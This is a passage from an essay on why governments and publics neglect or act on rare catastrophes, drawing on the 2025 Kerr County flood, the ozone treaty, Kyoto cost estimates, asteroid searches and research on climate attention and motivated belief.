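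Later research suggests that voters support prevention more than the election results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because people can favour preparedness without knowing whether their president has paid for any.

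Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that people seem to oppose such spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience with disasters. People who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness. A flood may therefore persuade some homeowners to buy insurance without making them more likely to support a levee or a warning system.

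### Kerr County before and after July 2025

Kerr County, Texas, lies along the upper Guadalupe River, in hills where heavy rain can turn a shallow river into a torrent within an hour. Its officials had experience with floods. In 1987 a flood killed ten teenagers who were leaving a church camp near Comfort, just downstream of the county. The local river authority then set up a network of flood gauges, but the network became unreliable and was out of use by 1999.

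After a deadly flood in 2015 at Wimberley, elsewhere in the same hills, county commissioners considered a new system of gauges and sirens that would cost about $1 million. One commissioner thought it a little extravagant. The county applied for federal grants, which the state distributes, and the state turned it down twice. The second time, after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the state gave priority to counties the hurricane had hit. In 2021 the county received about $10 million in federal pandemic recovery money and spent much of it on emergency radios and staff pay. In 2024 the state offered the river authority a grant for about 5 percent of the cost of a warning system and a loan for the rest, but the authority declined. Rob Kelly, the county's top elected official, later said that taxpayers would not have paid for a warning system.

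Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose more than 20 feet in about an hour and a half. The floods killed more than 130 people across central Texas, at least 117 of them in Kerr County. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. The National Weather Service had sent warnings to mobile phones, but many people were asleep or had no signal.

The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million. By that measure, a $1 million warning system would have been worth buying if it had even a 7 percent chance of saving one person. Nobody knows how many lives sirens would have saved that night. The town of Comfort had sirens and reported no deaths, but the flood reached it hours later, in daylight.

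In September 2025 Texas passed laws that keep camp cabins out of flood plains and require sirens in flood-prone parts of the counties affected. Legislators approved about $294 million, including about $200 million to match federal disaster aid and $50 million for sirens and gauges. The timing fits the explanation from experience, and the division of the money fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that governments favour relief. But experience does not fully account for the years of delay, because county officials knew about the danger and had a plan. Each possible funder left it to others to pay.

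### Dangers that have never happened

If people prepare for dangers based on experience, we should expect them to prepare very little for one with no past victims. Kates blamed poor flood planning partly on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred", and Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason. We should also expect the first serious accident to prompt a burst of work to prevent a repeat, and that work to fade afterward. This pattern is tolerable for floods because a town usually survives its first one.

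People may also fail to notice that a danger is missing from their plans. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8 percent of failures under "other". For a second group, the researchers removed several branches, including ignition faults, so "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it only about doubled. Experienced mechanics did little better, which suggests that asking experts to check a list of risks may not reveal what the list leaves out.

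Availability can also make people too afraid of something that has never happened. In the 1970s, biologists warned that organisms made by splicing genes might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues quote a later account of how the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, until people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A vivid story can partly substitute for a memory. AI has had such stories for decades, so the explanation predicts that people's concern about it will follow films and news reports more closely than evidence, but does not clearly predict that they will think too little about it.

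Insurance could provide a steadier response, since premiums are due whether or not anyone remembers the last disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, lists availability among the biases affecting the AI industry and proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. Insurers would have to price that cover using the kind of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unreliable. Governments have acted on ozone loss and asteroids without a record of past disasters, so a lack of experience alone cannot explain neglect.

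## Ozone and asteroids, two unfamiliar dangers that governments handled

Governments began to act on the loss of the ozone layer and the impact of large asteroids before anyone alive had experienced either. Both cases therefore test the idea that societies cannot respond to a danger without a past disaster to learn from.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has developed that idea furthest. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), he gives three reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. People don't easily think of something that has not happened in living memory. Very large death tolls numb people's feelings. And the threat of punishment, which makes a factory owner careful with a boiler, loses its force because no company could pay for a global disaster and there might be no court left to order payment.

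The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, the collective action problem of shepherds who share a pasture and need an enforceable agreement to protect it. Rare catastrophes would be a problem even for a country that was alone in the world, because its people could still misjudge the danger. Wiener had used the phrase earlier in *Book Reviews* (2005), a journal feature in which he discussed *Catastrophe* by the American judge Richard Posner. He pointed out there that overuse of a shared resource usually gives warnings, such as rising prices, and that communities often respond with quotas or taxes. An asteroid may give no warning, so a society facing this kind of rare catastrophe first needs someone to look for it.

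Wiener concludes that the best argument for early precaution is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Doctors can try an uncertain new drug on a few patients and stop if it harms them, but nobody can test a risk of extinction this way. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar risks. His earlier review is more cautious, because it mentions research in which people exaggerated rare risks they dreaded.

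### From a theory to a treaty

Manufacturers first put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators partly because the alternatives could burn or poison people. Aerosol cans later became the main use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these seemingly safe gases threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

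Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts that an executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and American production fell by nearly 95 percent. Sunstein suggests that people acted because they could easily picture skin cancer and because giving up spray cans caused them little hardship.

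European governments were unconvinced. Their voters showed little interest, and Britain in particular listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. American resolve then weakened. In 1982, members of the US delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known earlier what they knew by then. The talks were still deadlocked in 1984.

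In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. The "hole" made the danger vivid, and a major scientific review the next year concluded that continued growth in CFCs would destroy much more ozone. Industry was also changing its position. By 1986 American companies had made progress on substitutes and saw a chance to sell them abroad, and DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze. A study by President Reagan's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within his administration over whether controls were worth their cost.

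In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998. This was a compromise between the 95 percent cut that the United States proposed and the freeze that Europe proposed. Three years later governments agreed to phase out several CFCs. If countries keep to the treaty, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 edition of the official scientific assessment that United Nations agencies help to produce.

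The American aerosol ban is the clearest evidence here that a government can act on a theory alone. The treaty is weaker evidence, because the talks succeeded only after scientists discovered the hole. But people knew of the hole only from instrument readings over an almost uninhabited continent, and voters had not suffered a disaster. If measurements are striking enough, they can apparently substitute in part for experience of harm.

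### The arithmetic of acting alone

The ozone layer protects everyone, so each country could have let the others pay to save it. The American figures show why the United States had little reason to try this. The table also gives estimates for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which richer countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level. Sunstein takes the EPA's ozone figures from the economist Scott Barrett and bases the Kyoto figures on work by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

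| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) | Net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Kyoto, US acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |

(The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.)

If the United States had not complied with the Montreal Protocol while every other country did, it would have saved $21 billion. Assuming American cuts brought the same benefits whether or not other countries made cuts too, it would also have lost $1,373 billion in benefits, or about $65 for every dollar saved.

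These estimates are shaky because they rest on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and the total depends heavily on how analysts value deaths so far in the future. Sunstein also allows that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But even if the agency overstated the benefits 60-fold, the benefits of unilateral cuts would still have exceeded the costs.

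The United States wanted a treaty anyway, because acting alone would mostly have bought time while other countries' use of CFCs grew.

| Expected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| US acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Sunstein says countries had no incentive to defect from the ozone treaty, which seems right for the United States but too strong for everyone else. Developing countries wanted refrigerators, had done little to cause the problem and in many cases had less to gain, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. The treaty gave them extra time to comply and a fund that began with $400 million, and it threatened trade sanctions against countries that broke the rules. Some temptation to defect remained. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced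 much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

### Why Kyoto looked like a bad bargain

Kyoto's benefits to the United States look small because the treaty would have done little to slow climate change, which Nordhaus and Boyer estimated would cost the world about $4 trillion in total. Kyoto set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, and they estimated that it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Its cost to the United States depended on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and ranged from $91 billion, more than seven times the benefit, to $852 billion.

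On these numbers Kyoto was not an ordinary collective action problem for the United States, which would have lost even if every party had complied. Months before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries. Sunstein offers the figures as a guide to what American officials believed at the time, and does not claim that they were correct. (Industry campaigns against climate science also influenced what Americans believed.)

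National character doesn't explain the difference well, because the main actors swapped sides. Britain and other European countries had resisted controls on CFCs but supported Kyoto, while the United States did the opposite. Kyoto also required less of some European countries than it seemed to. Germany accepted a cut of 8 percent from 1990 levels when its emissions were already 10 percent below them because East German industry had collapsed.

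Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much broader the response has to be. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and refrigerators can run on other gases, but fossil fuels power most of the world's vehicles and much of its industry. Magraw's point seems to add to Sunstein's account more than it contradicts it, since the problem's breadth is a large part of why solving it looked so expensive.

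More recent estimates make acting alone look much better. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, calculate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $226 of damage within the United States and $216 within the European Union. They lower both figures by about a fifth because the cuts would be spread out until 2050, then compare them with the cost of avoiding each further ton. The United States could remove 86 percent of its emissions, and the European Union 84 percent, before the next ton cost more to avoid than the damage it would do at home.

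The result depends on how Bilal and Känzig measure damage. Earlier studies mostly measured how a country's output changes when its own weather is unusually warm. Bilal and Känzig looked at years when the whole planet was unusually warm, for instance because of El Niño, and found much larger losses. They attribute the difference to storms, droughts and heatwaves, which follow global temperature more closely than local temperature. With the older method, the share of emissions worth cutting for a country acting alone falls to about 30 percent, and 23 percent would be worth cutting even if warming did no harm.

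Bilal and Känzig rightly advise caution about the higher figures, which rest on only 60 years of data and have wide margins of error. The figures also imply that another 2°C of warming by 2100 would leave output 51 percent lower than it would be without that warming. The calculation for Europe uses American figures for the cost of cutting emissions. But the conclusion does not depend on the full estimate. Costs rise at a fairly steady rate as cuts deepen, so if the damage were half as large, the United States could still profitably remove roughly half its emissions.

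Smaller countries have less reason to cut emissions by themselves. If damage is proportional to the size of the economy, a country with a tenth of American output suffers only about $23 of the harm from each ton it emits, so it gains from making only the cheapest cuts alone. Even the United States bears only about a sixth of the worldwide damage from its emissions, which Bilal and Känzig put at $1,367 a ton, so countries would still gain from a treaty. But if these estimates are even roughly right, free-riding can't be the main reason the largest economies haven't made all the cuts that would pay for themselves.

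### Finding the large asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same week, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. In 1998, at Congress's direction, NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached the target a few years late. Astronomers have now found about 95 percent of them, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

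The search for asteroids was a bargain even on pessimistic assumptions. In the 1990s astronomers estimated that an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity, then about 1.5 billion people, happened roughly once every 500,000 years. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, about 140 of them American. Posner valued each life lost to such a catastrophe at only $50,000, far below the $7 million that Wiener gives as the US government's figure for health rules at the time. The expected annual loss from American deaths alone is $7 million at Posner's value and nearly $1 billion at the government's. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search. Finding an asteroid saves nobody unless someone can then deflect it or move people out of its way, but at the government's value the search would be worth its cost even if those efforts would probably fail.

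As with ozone, one rich country had reason to pay for everyone's protection, and on these figures it could have justified paying much more. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

Spending also rose after a near miss, as the flood cases suggest it would. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide, which nobody had detected beforehand, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. About 1,500 people were hurt, mostly by flying glass. NASA's budget for this work doubled from about $20 million in 2012 to about $40 million in 2014. By the mid-2020s it was more than $200 million a year, most of it for a new space telescope.

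Part of the money paid for DART, a NASA mission costing about $325 million that tested whether people could move an asteroid. In September 2022 the spacecraft crashed on purpose into Dimorphos, a rock about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The crash shortened the rock's orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Wiener had warned in 2005 that trying to deflect an asteroid might make its collision with the Earth worse or break it into several dangerous pieces. NASA avoided that danger by choosing a target that posed no threat to the Earth before or after the test.

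### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. By late January the chance had passed 1 percent, the level at which astronomers had agreed in advance to issue an international warning. The chance rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, then fell below 0.01 percent within a week.

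Such a rise and fall is normal. After a few observations, astronomers can say only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line. Suppose the line is a million kilometres long and the Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1.3 percent. Better observations might shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, and the chance would rise to 3.2 percent although the asteroid had not changed course. When the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Space agencies explained this publicly while the number was still rising, and published each new estimate as it came.

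Governments did not have to spend much on 2024 YR4, so the episode tested their ability to communicate a risk more than their willingness to pay to remove one. If the chance of impact had stayed at 3 percent, a deflection mission costing as much as DART would have been worth launching as long as the average damage across the possible impact sites was about $11 billion. Voters would still have had to accept a 97 percent chance that the mission was unnecessary.

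### Why calm was possible

Separate teams in Europe and the United States could use the laws of motion to calculate the asteroid's odds of impact and check one another's work. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, so no company had a reason to dispute the results. The cost was small enough for one agency's budget, and events at Jupiter and Chelyabinsk had shown that impacts happen.

Governments protected the ozone layer with fewer of these advantages. Scientists could not calculate the harm nearly as precisely, and a large industry fought controls for more than a decade. In both cases, prevention cost little compared with the harm, but American officials did not think this was true of the Kyoto Protocol. Three cases cannot prove that cost matters most, but they suggest that governments can act without a past disaster, and even without agreement on the odds, when prevention is cheap.

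AI resembles ozone in the 1970s more than it resembles asteroids. The evidence of danger is largely theoretical, no one can calculate the odds, and the companies that would have to change have a lot to lose. They also compete, so any company that slowed down would risk falling behind. Some precautions, such as testing models before release, cost little, as giving up aerosol cans did. Halting development would cost far more, and AI has no obvious substitutes like those that eventually led DuPont to change its position.

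## Why climate change fades from daily attention

Climate change mostly comes slowly, unlike the ozone hole and the dark marks on Jupiter, which were discovered suddenly. People who know about climate change and fear it may still go weeks without mentioning it. Researchers have traced this silence to social rules, the way people perceive gradual change, and limits on how much anyone can worry about at once.

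### A warm winter in Norway

In the winter of 2000–2001, the first snow reached a rural community in western Norway two months late. Ice fishing was impossible, and the ski industry had to invest in artificial snow. Newspapers explicitly linked the warm weather to global warming. Yet according to the sociologist Kari Norgaard in *Living in Denial* (2011), residents wrote no letters to the editor about it, put no pressure on politicians and did not cut down on fossil fuels. She spent that winter interviewing and observing people in the community, which she calls Bygdaby to hide its identity.

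The residents were well educated and politically aware, and they did not dispute the science. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from the book, a woman named Vigdis tells Norgaard that global warming frightens her when she thinks about it but does not enter her everyday life. A teacher named Kjersti says, "We live in one way, and we think in another." Norgaard calls this a double reality, an idea she adapts from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who wrote that people in the nuclear age know a war could kill them at any moment but live as though they did not know this.

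Climate change made people feel guilty, helpless and afraid of the future, according to a summary of one of Kari Norgaard's lectures, KlimaTV's *Kari Norgaard* (2014). Norwegians had a particular reason for guilt because their country owed much of its wealth to oil and gas. Unwritten rules of conversation kept these feelings under control. Small talk was supposed to stay light, so neighbours could remark on the odd weather but not dwell on what it meant. Political meetings kept to local matters, and teachers felt they should leave their pupils with some hope. Norgaard also draws on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from those around them what to ignore and then see it as naturally irrelevant.

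The silence about climate change continued despite the newspaper stories, which suggests that ignorance did not cause it. Norgaard argues that more information would mostly have produced more guilt and fear, which people were already handling by changing the subject.

Her evidence comes from one community and one winter, with no similar town where people talked freely to compare it with, so it can't show that the silence caused the inaction. Ingrid, a student she interviewed, gave a simpler reason when she said that many people think they can't do anything about the problem anyway. They were largely right, since nothing a small town did would have changed its winters. This collective action problem would discourage action even among people who discussed the climate often.

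Norwegian politicians also talked about climate change more than the residents of Bygdaby did, so people can avoid a subject in daily conversation and still elect politicians who deal with it. Norway had taxed carbon dioxide since 1991. Its government opposed gas-fired power stations because of their emissions, and resigned in March 2000 after losing a parliamentary vote over them.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

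The warm winter in Bygdaby was hard to miss, but most warming is easy to miss. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those containing words about the weather.

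For each county and week, Moore and colleagues compared the number of weather posts with how far the temperature departed from the local 1981–1990 average for that time of year. Temperatures had changed more in some places and seasons than in others since then, so they could compare counties where a given temperature was new with counties that had already had it for several years.

People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but only for a while. In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the old average stopped attracting extra comment once a county had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People in counties that had recently warmed also commented more on cold weather, including cold that would have been ordinary in the 1980s. This pattern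 suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

Suppose a region warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. After 80 years the region will be 4°C warmer than at the start. But the years they compare against will be, on average, only five years back, so the current year will seem 0.25°C too warm, just as it did decades earlier. Ordinary variation from year to year can easily hide a difference that small. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to climate projections with very high emissions, 26 percent of years in this century came out cooler than people would expect.

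When unusual weather persists for years, people apparently stop being surprised by it but mind it just as much. Moore and colleagues checked whether people stopped mentioning the heat because they had adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood worsened in unusual cold and in unusual humid heat, and still did so after five to ten years of the same conditions.

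This resembles the flood insurance results, in which recent floods counted for more than old ones. But while a homeowner who forgets an old flood misjudges a danger that may have changed little, forgetting the winters of the 1980s means losing the evidence that anything has changed.

Twitter users are not typical of the public, and what they find worth posting about the weather may have little to do with their beliefs about the climate. The study also covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be less likely to come to seem normal. People can also see the change in graphs of temperature records, without relying on their own memories.

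### A graph of temperatures and a record of ice

The kind of graph also affects how large the impact of climate change seems. Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues compared two kinds in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw the town's average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, while the others saw only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. Liu and colleagues made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time.

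| Rating from 1 to 10 | Saw temperatures | Saw the lake record |
|---|---|---|
| How much climate change had affected the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much the temperature had changed | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much the frequency of freezing had changed | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The difference in the first row is 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. About 61 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw temperatures. The second row is odder, because people who never saw a temperature thought temperatures had changed more than people who saw them did.

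A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests an explanation. The researchers had generated all the data with a steady trend and no sudden break, but 73 percent of those who saw the lake record thought they saw one, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who perceived a break gave higher ratings of the impact of climate change. Temperatures scatter from year to year, and a slow rise can look like part of the scatter. A lake either freezes or it doesn't, so a stretch of mostly frozen winters followed by a stretch of mostly open water looks like a sudden change. A statistical model that Liu and colleagues designed to locate breaks also found sharper breaks in the lake records.

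Some of the effect may come from feelings about ice and skating. When the researchers relabelled the same yes-or-no graph as winters above or below 29°F, the new labels made a difference only where the trend was unclear. The main result also held for five real lakes, with average ratings of 7.8 for the ice record and 6.7 for temperatures. These lakes had some of the strongest trends on record, so data from a typical lake might make less of an impression.

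A lake record is accurate, and the loss of ice matters to people who skate. But if the record works partly by making the change look sudden, anyone who uses it to persuade should say that the change was gradual. Each session lasted only about two minutes, and nobody measured whether participants later acted differently. The experience of Bygdaby suggests they might not have, because its residents had their own yes-or-no evidence when the ice fishing failed and kept quiet about it.

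### Whether people run out of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber argues that worry, more than calculation, drives people to take precautions. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she describes two experiments in which people chose between a certain $9 and a 90 percent chance of $10, which is also worth $9 on average. When people read the odds, 72 percent took the certain $9. When they learned the odds by drawing cards from a deck, only 24 percent did. Someone who draws ten cards has a 35 percent chance of never seeing a card that pays nothing, and recent draws influence people more than earlier ones. Weber argues that, in the same way, people who judge global warming by their own experience will usually find little to fear.

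Weber also applied to climate change the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", a phrase that the Association for Psychological Science credits to Patricia Linville and a co-author. If the idea is right, worry about a new threat should reduce worry about older ones. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber uses it to explain why American concern about climate change dipped after the attacks of September 2001 and again in the financial crisis of 2008. In her 2006 paper, she warns that campaigns about global warming could also make people less concerned about other dangers.

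Covid-19 provided a much better test, because it gave whole populations a new worry within weeks. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. The fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale.

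Public attention to climate change fell sharply when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The share of British Twitter posts containing the word "climate" dropped by 56 percent, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the months after it began. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80 percent fewer links about climate change as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during the wildfires and droughts of that autumn. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as worry about Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

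Attention therefore seems to be limited in a way that worry is not. Weber's explanation of the earlier dips treated attention and worry as the same thing. Some evidence conflicts with this distinction, including a small drop in concern in Norway during the pandemic and studies of the 2008 recession that found people took climate change less seriously. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may since have become a permanent worry for many people.

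Even war does not seem to displace worry about the climate. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44 percent of those it had affected least. This was a single survey, so it can't show that the war raised anyone's concern. Some respondents may also choose the top of any scale, which would make the two answers rise together. Still, if war used up people's capacity to worry, those hit hardest should have been less concerned about the weather than the others.

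These results fit Norgaard's interviews surprisingly well. Vigdis was afraid when she sat down and thought about global warming, and people answering a survey do roughly the same. A survey can therefore record real fear in someone who will not think about the subject again for a month.

### Whether climate change feels far away

Another popular explanation is that climate change feels like a distant threat to other people, in other places, at a later time. Weber (2006) argues that people picture a hurricane due tomorrow in detail, but think of coastal flooding 50 years from now in abstract terms that stir little feeling. By contrast, the cost of preventing the flooding, such as higher petrol prices, is immediate and easy to picture.

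Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) argue in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them. They also point out that people who see it as distant are not consistently less willing to act, and that experiments that make it feel closer often fail to change what people do.

The British survey supports a moderate version of their view. Evensen and colleagues asked people in June 2020 whether climate change or Covid-19 was the bigger threat to the future of three places.

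| Threat to the future of | Climate change | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 42% | 43% |
| Europe | 45% | 40% |
| The world | 55% | 33% |

Distance poorly explains why climate change fades from daily attention. People in Britain saw climate change as a bigger threat to the world than to their own country, but even during a lockdown, almost as many said it was the bigger threat to Britain as said the virus was. In Bygdaby, residents could see the lack of snow from their windows.

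### Low concern or low priority

Americans also worry about climate change more than they talk about it. In polls by Yale and George Mason universities between 2022 and 2024, more than 60 percent said they were at least somewhat worried about global warming, while about two-thirds said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. When the Pew Research Center asked in January 2023 what the president and Congress should treat as a top priority, 37 percent chose climate change and 75 percent chose the economy. Climate change ranked 17th of 21 issues. Answers in these surveys differed widely by party.

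People's concern about climate change may also be mild. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2020), Weber describes a study by one of her students in which people rated many hazards for dread, the feeling that a danger is uncontrollable and catastrophic. Climate change scored far below the average hazard, although extreme weather scored high. Weber does not recommend frightening people more, because fear is unpleasant and people look for a quick way to relieve it. They may take a single precaution, feel better and stop, a pattern she first noticed among Illinois farmers.

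A problem can be a low public priority without being neglected. Few people would name house fires as the country's most important problem, but building codes stay in force whether or not anyone is thinking about fire. Deeper cuts in emissions, by contrast, usually need new laws, and Moore and colleagues note that governments tend to make new policy in the short periods when a problem has the public's attention.

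## Why climate beliefs follow politics and misjudge other people

People are deeply divided over climate change, though average levels of concern don't show it. In the United States, people who are suspicious of business tend to see climate change as a serious danger, and people who are suspicious of regulation tend not to, although both can read the same scientific reports. Most people also underestimate how many of their fellow citizens want something done about climate change.

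### What a false belief costs the believer

A farmer who misjudges the last frost and plants too early can lose his crop. If the crop is worth $50,000 and a late frost comes in two years out of five, his mistake costs him $20,000 on average, and he finds out within weeks. A voter who misjudges climate change loses almost nothing. Suppose a better climate policy would be worth $10,000 to her and to each of about 340 million other Americans, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether the country gets it.

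| Mistake | Expected cost to the person who makes it | Expected cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer plants too early | $20,000 | Almost nothing |
| Voter misjudges the climate | A tenth of a cent | About $340,000 |

A voter would lose more by spending an evening reading about the climate than she loses by being wrong about it. If her friends share her mistake, she could also lose some of them by changing her mind. A voter who cares about strangers has a good reason to get the answer right, but she will get no feedback if she gets it wrong, because one vote almost never decides an election.

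The idea that people reason better when they suffer the consequences of their errors is old. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan opens his chapter on the subject with a passage from Descartes, who expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about their own affairs than in a scholar's speculations. Caplan uses the term "rational irrationality" for voters' holding comfortable false beliefs that do them almost no harm. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) treats irrationality as a good that people consume, and says they consume a lot of it in politics and religion because their errors there have almost no consequences for them. The result is harmful when an error hurts society much more than it hurts the believer, as in an election.

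Economists already had a simpler theory, rational ignorance, in which voters don't learn about politics because it isn't worth the effort. But people who only lacked information should be unsure, and Caplan points out that people with political and religious beliefs are often very sure and err in a consistent direction. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman prefers plain ignorance as an explanation. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), he recalls a conference where economists asked why governments still gave foreign aid even though the economist Peter Bauer had taught that it did harm. They suggested various bad motives, including that supporting aid makes people feel good. Most supporters of aid may never have come across Bauer's arguments.

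Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, agrees with Caplan that false beliefs do the individual little harm, but he thinks people adopt them because they mark membership in a group. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that climate change worries him, and a hypothetical English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Each might lose the goodwill of people they depend on, and neither could change the climate by being right. Judging evidence by whether it fits the views of one's own group is called identity-protective reasoning, and Kahan and colleagues think people mostly do it without noticing.

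Unlike Kahan's explanation, Caplan's would apply even to someone who lived alone, since a belief can be comforting even if nobody else knows about it. The two also expect different errors. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan focuses on mistakes that most people share, such as doubting the benefits of free trade. In a reply to critics, Caplan says that economists and the public disagree much more than the far left and far right of the American public do. Kahan expects rival groups to err in opposite directions, or one group to be right for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. If Caplan is right, it should help to make people lose more when they are wrong, for instance by having them bet on their beliefs. If Kahan is right, hearing the science from someone in their own group would help more.

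### Knowledge of science and the political divide

If ignorance explained low concern about climate change, people who knew more science should be more worried. Kahan and colleagues tested this with a nationally representative online sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). Participants answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved 14 mathematical word problems. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, though many people say ten.)

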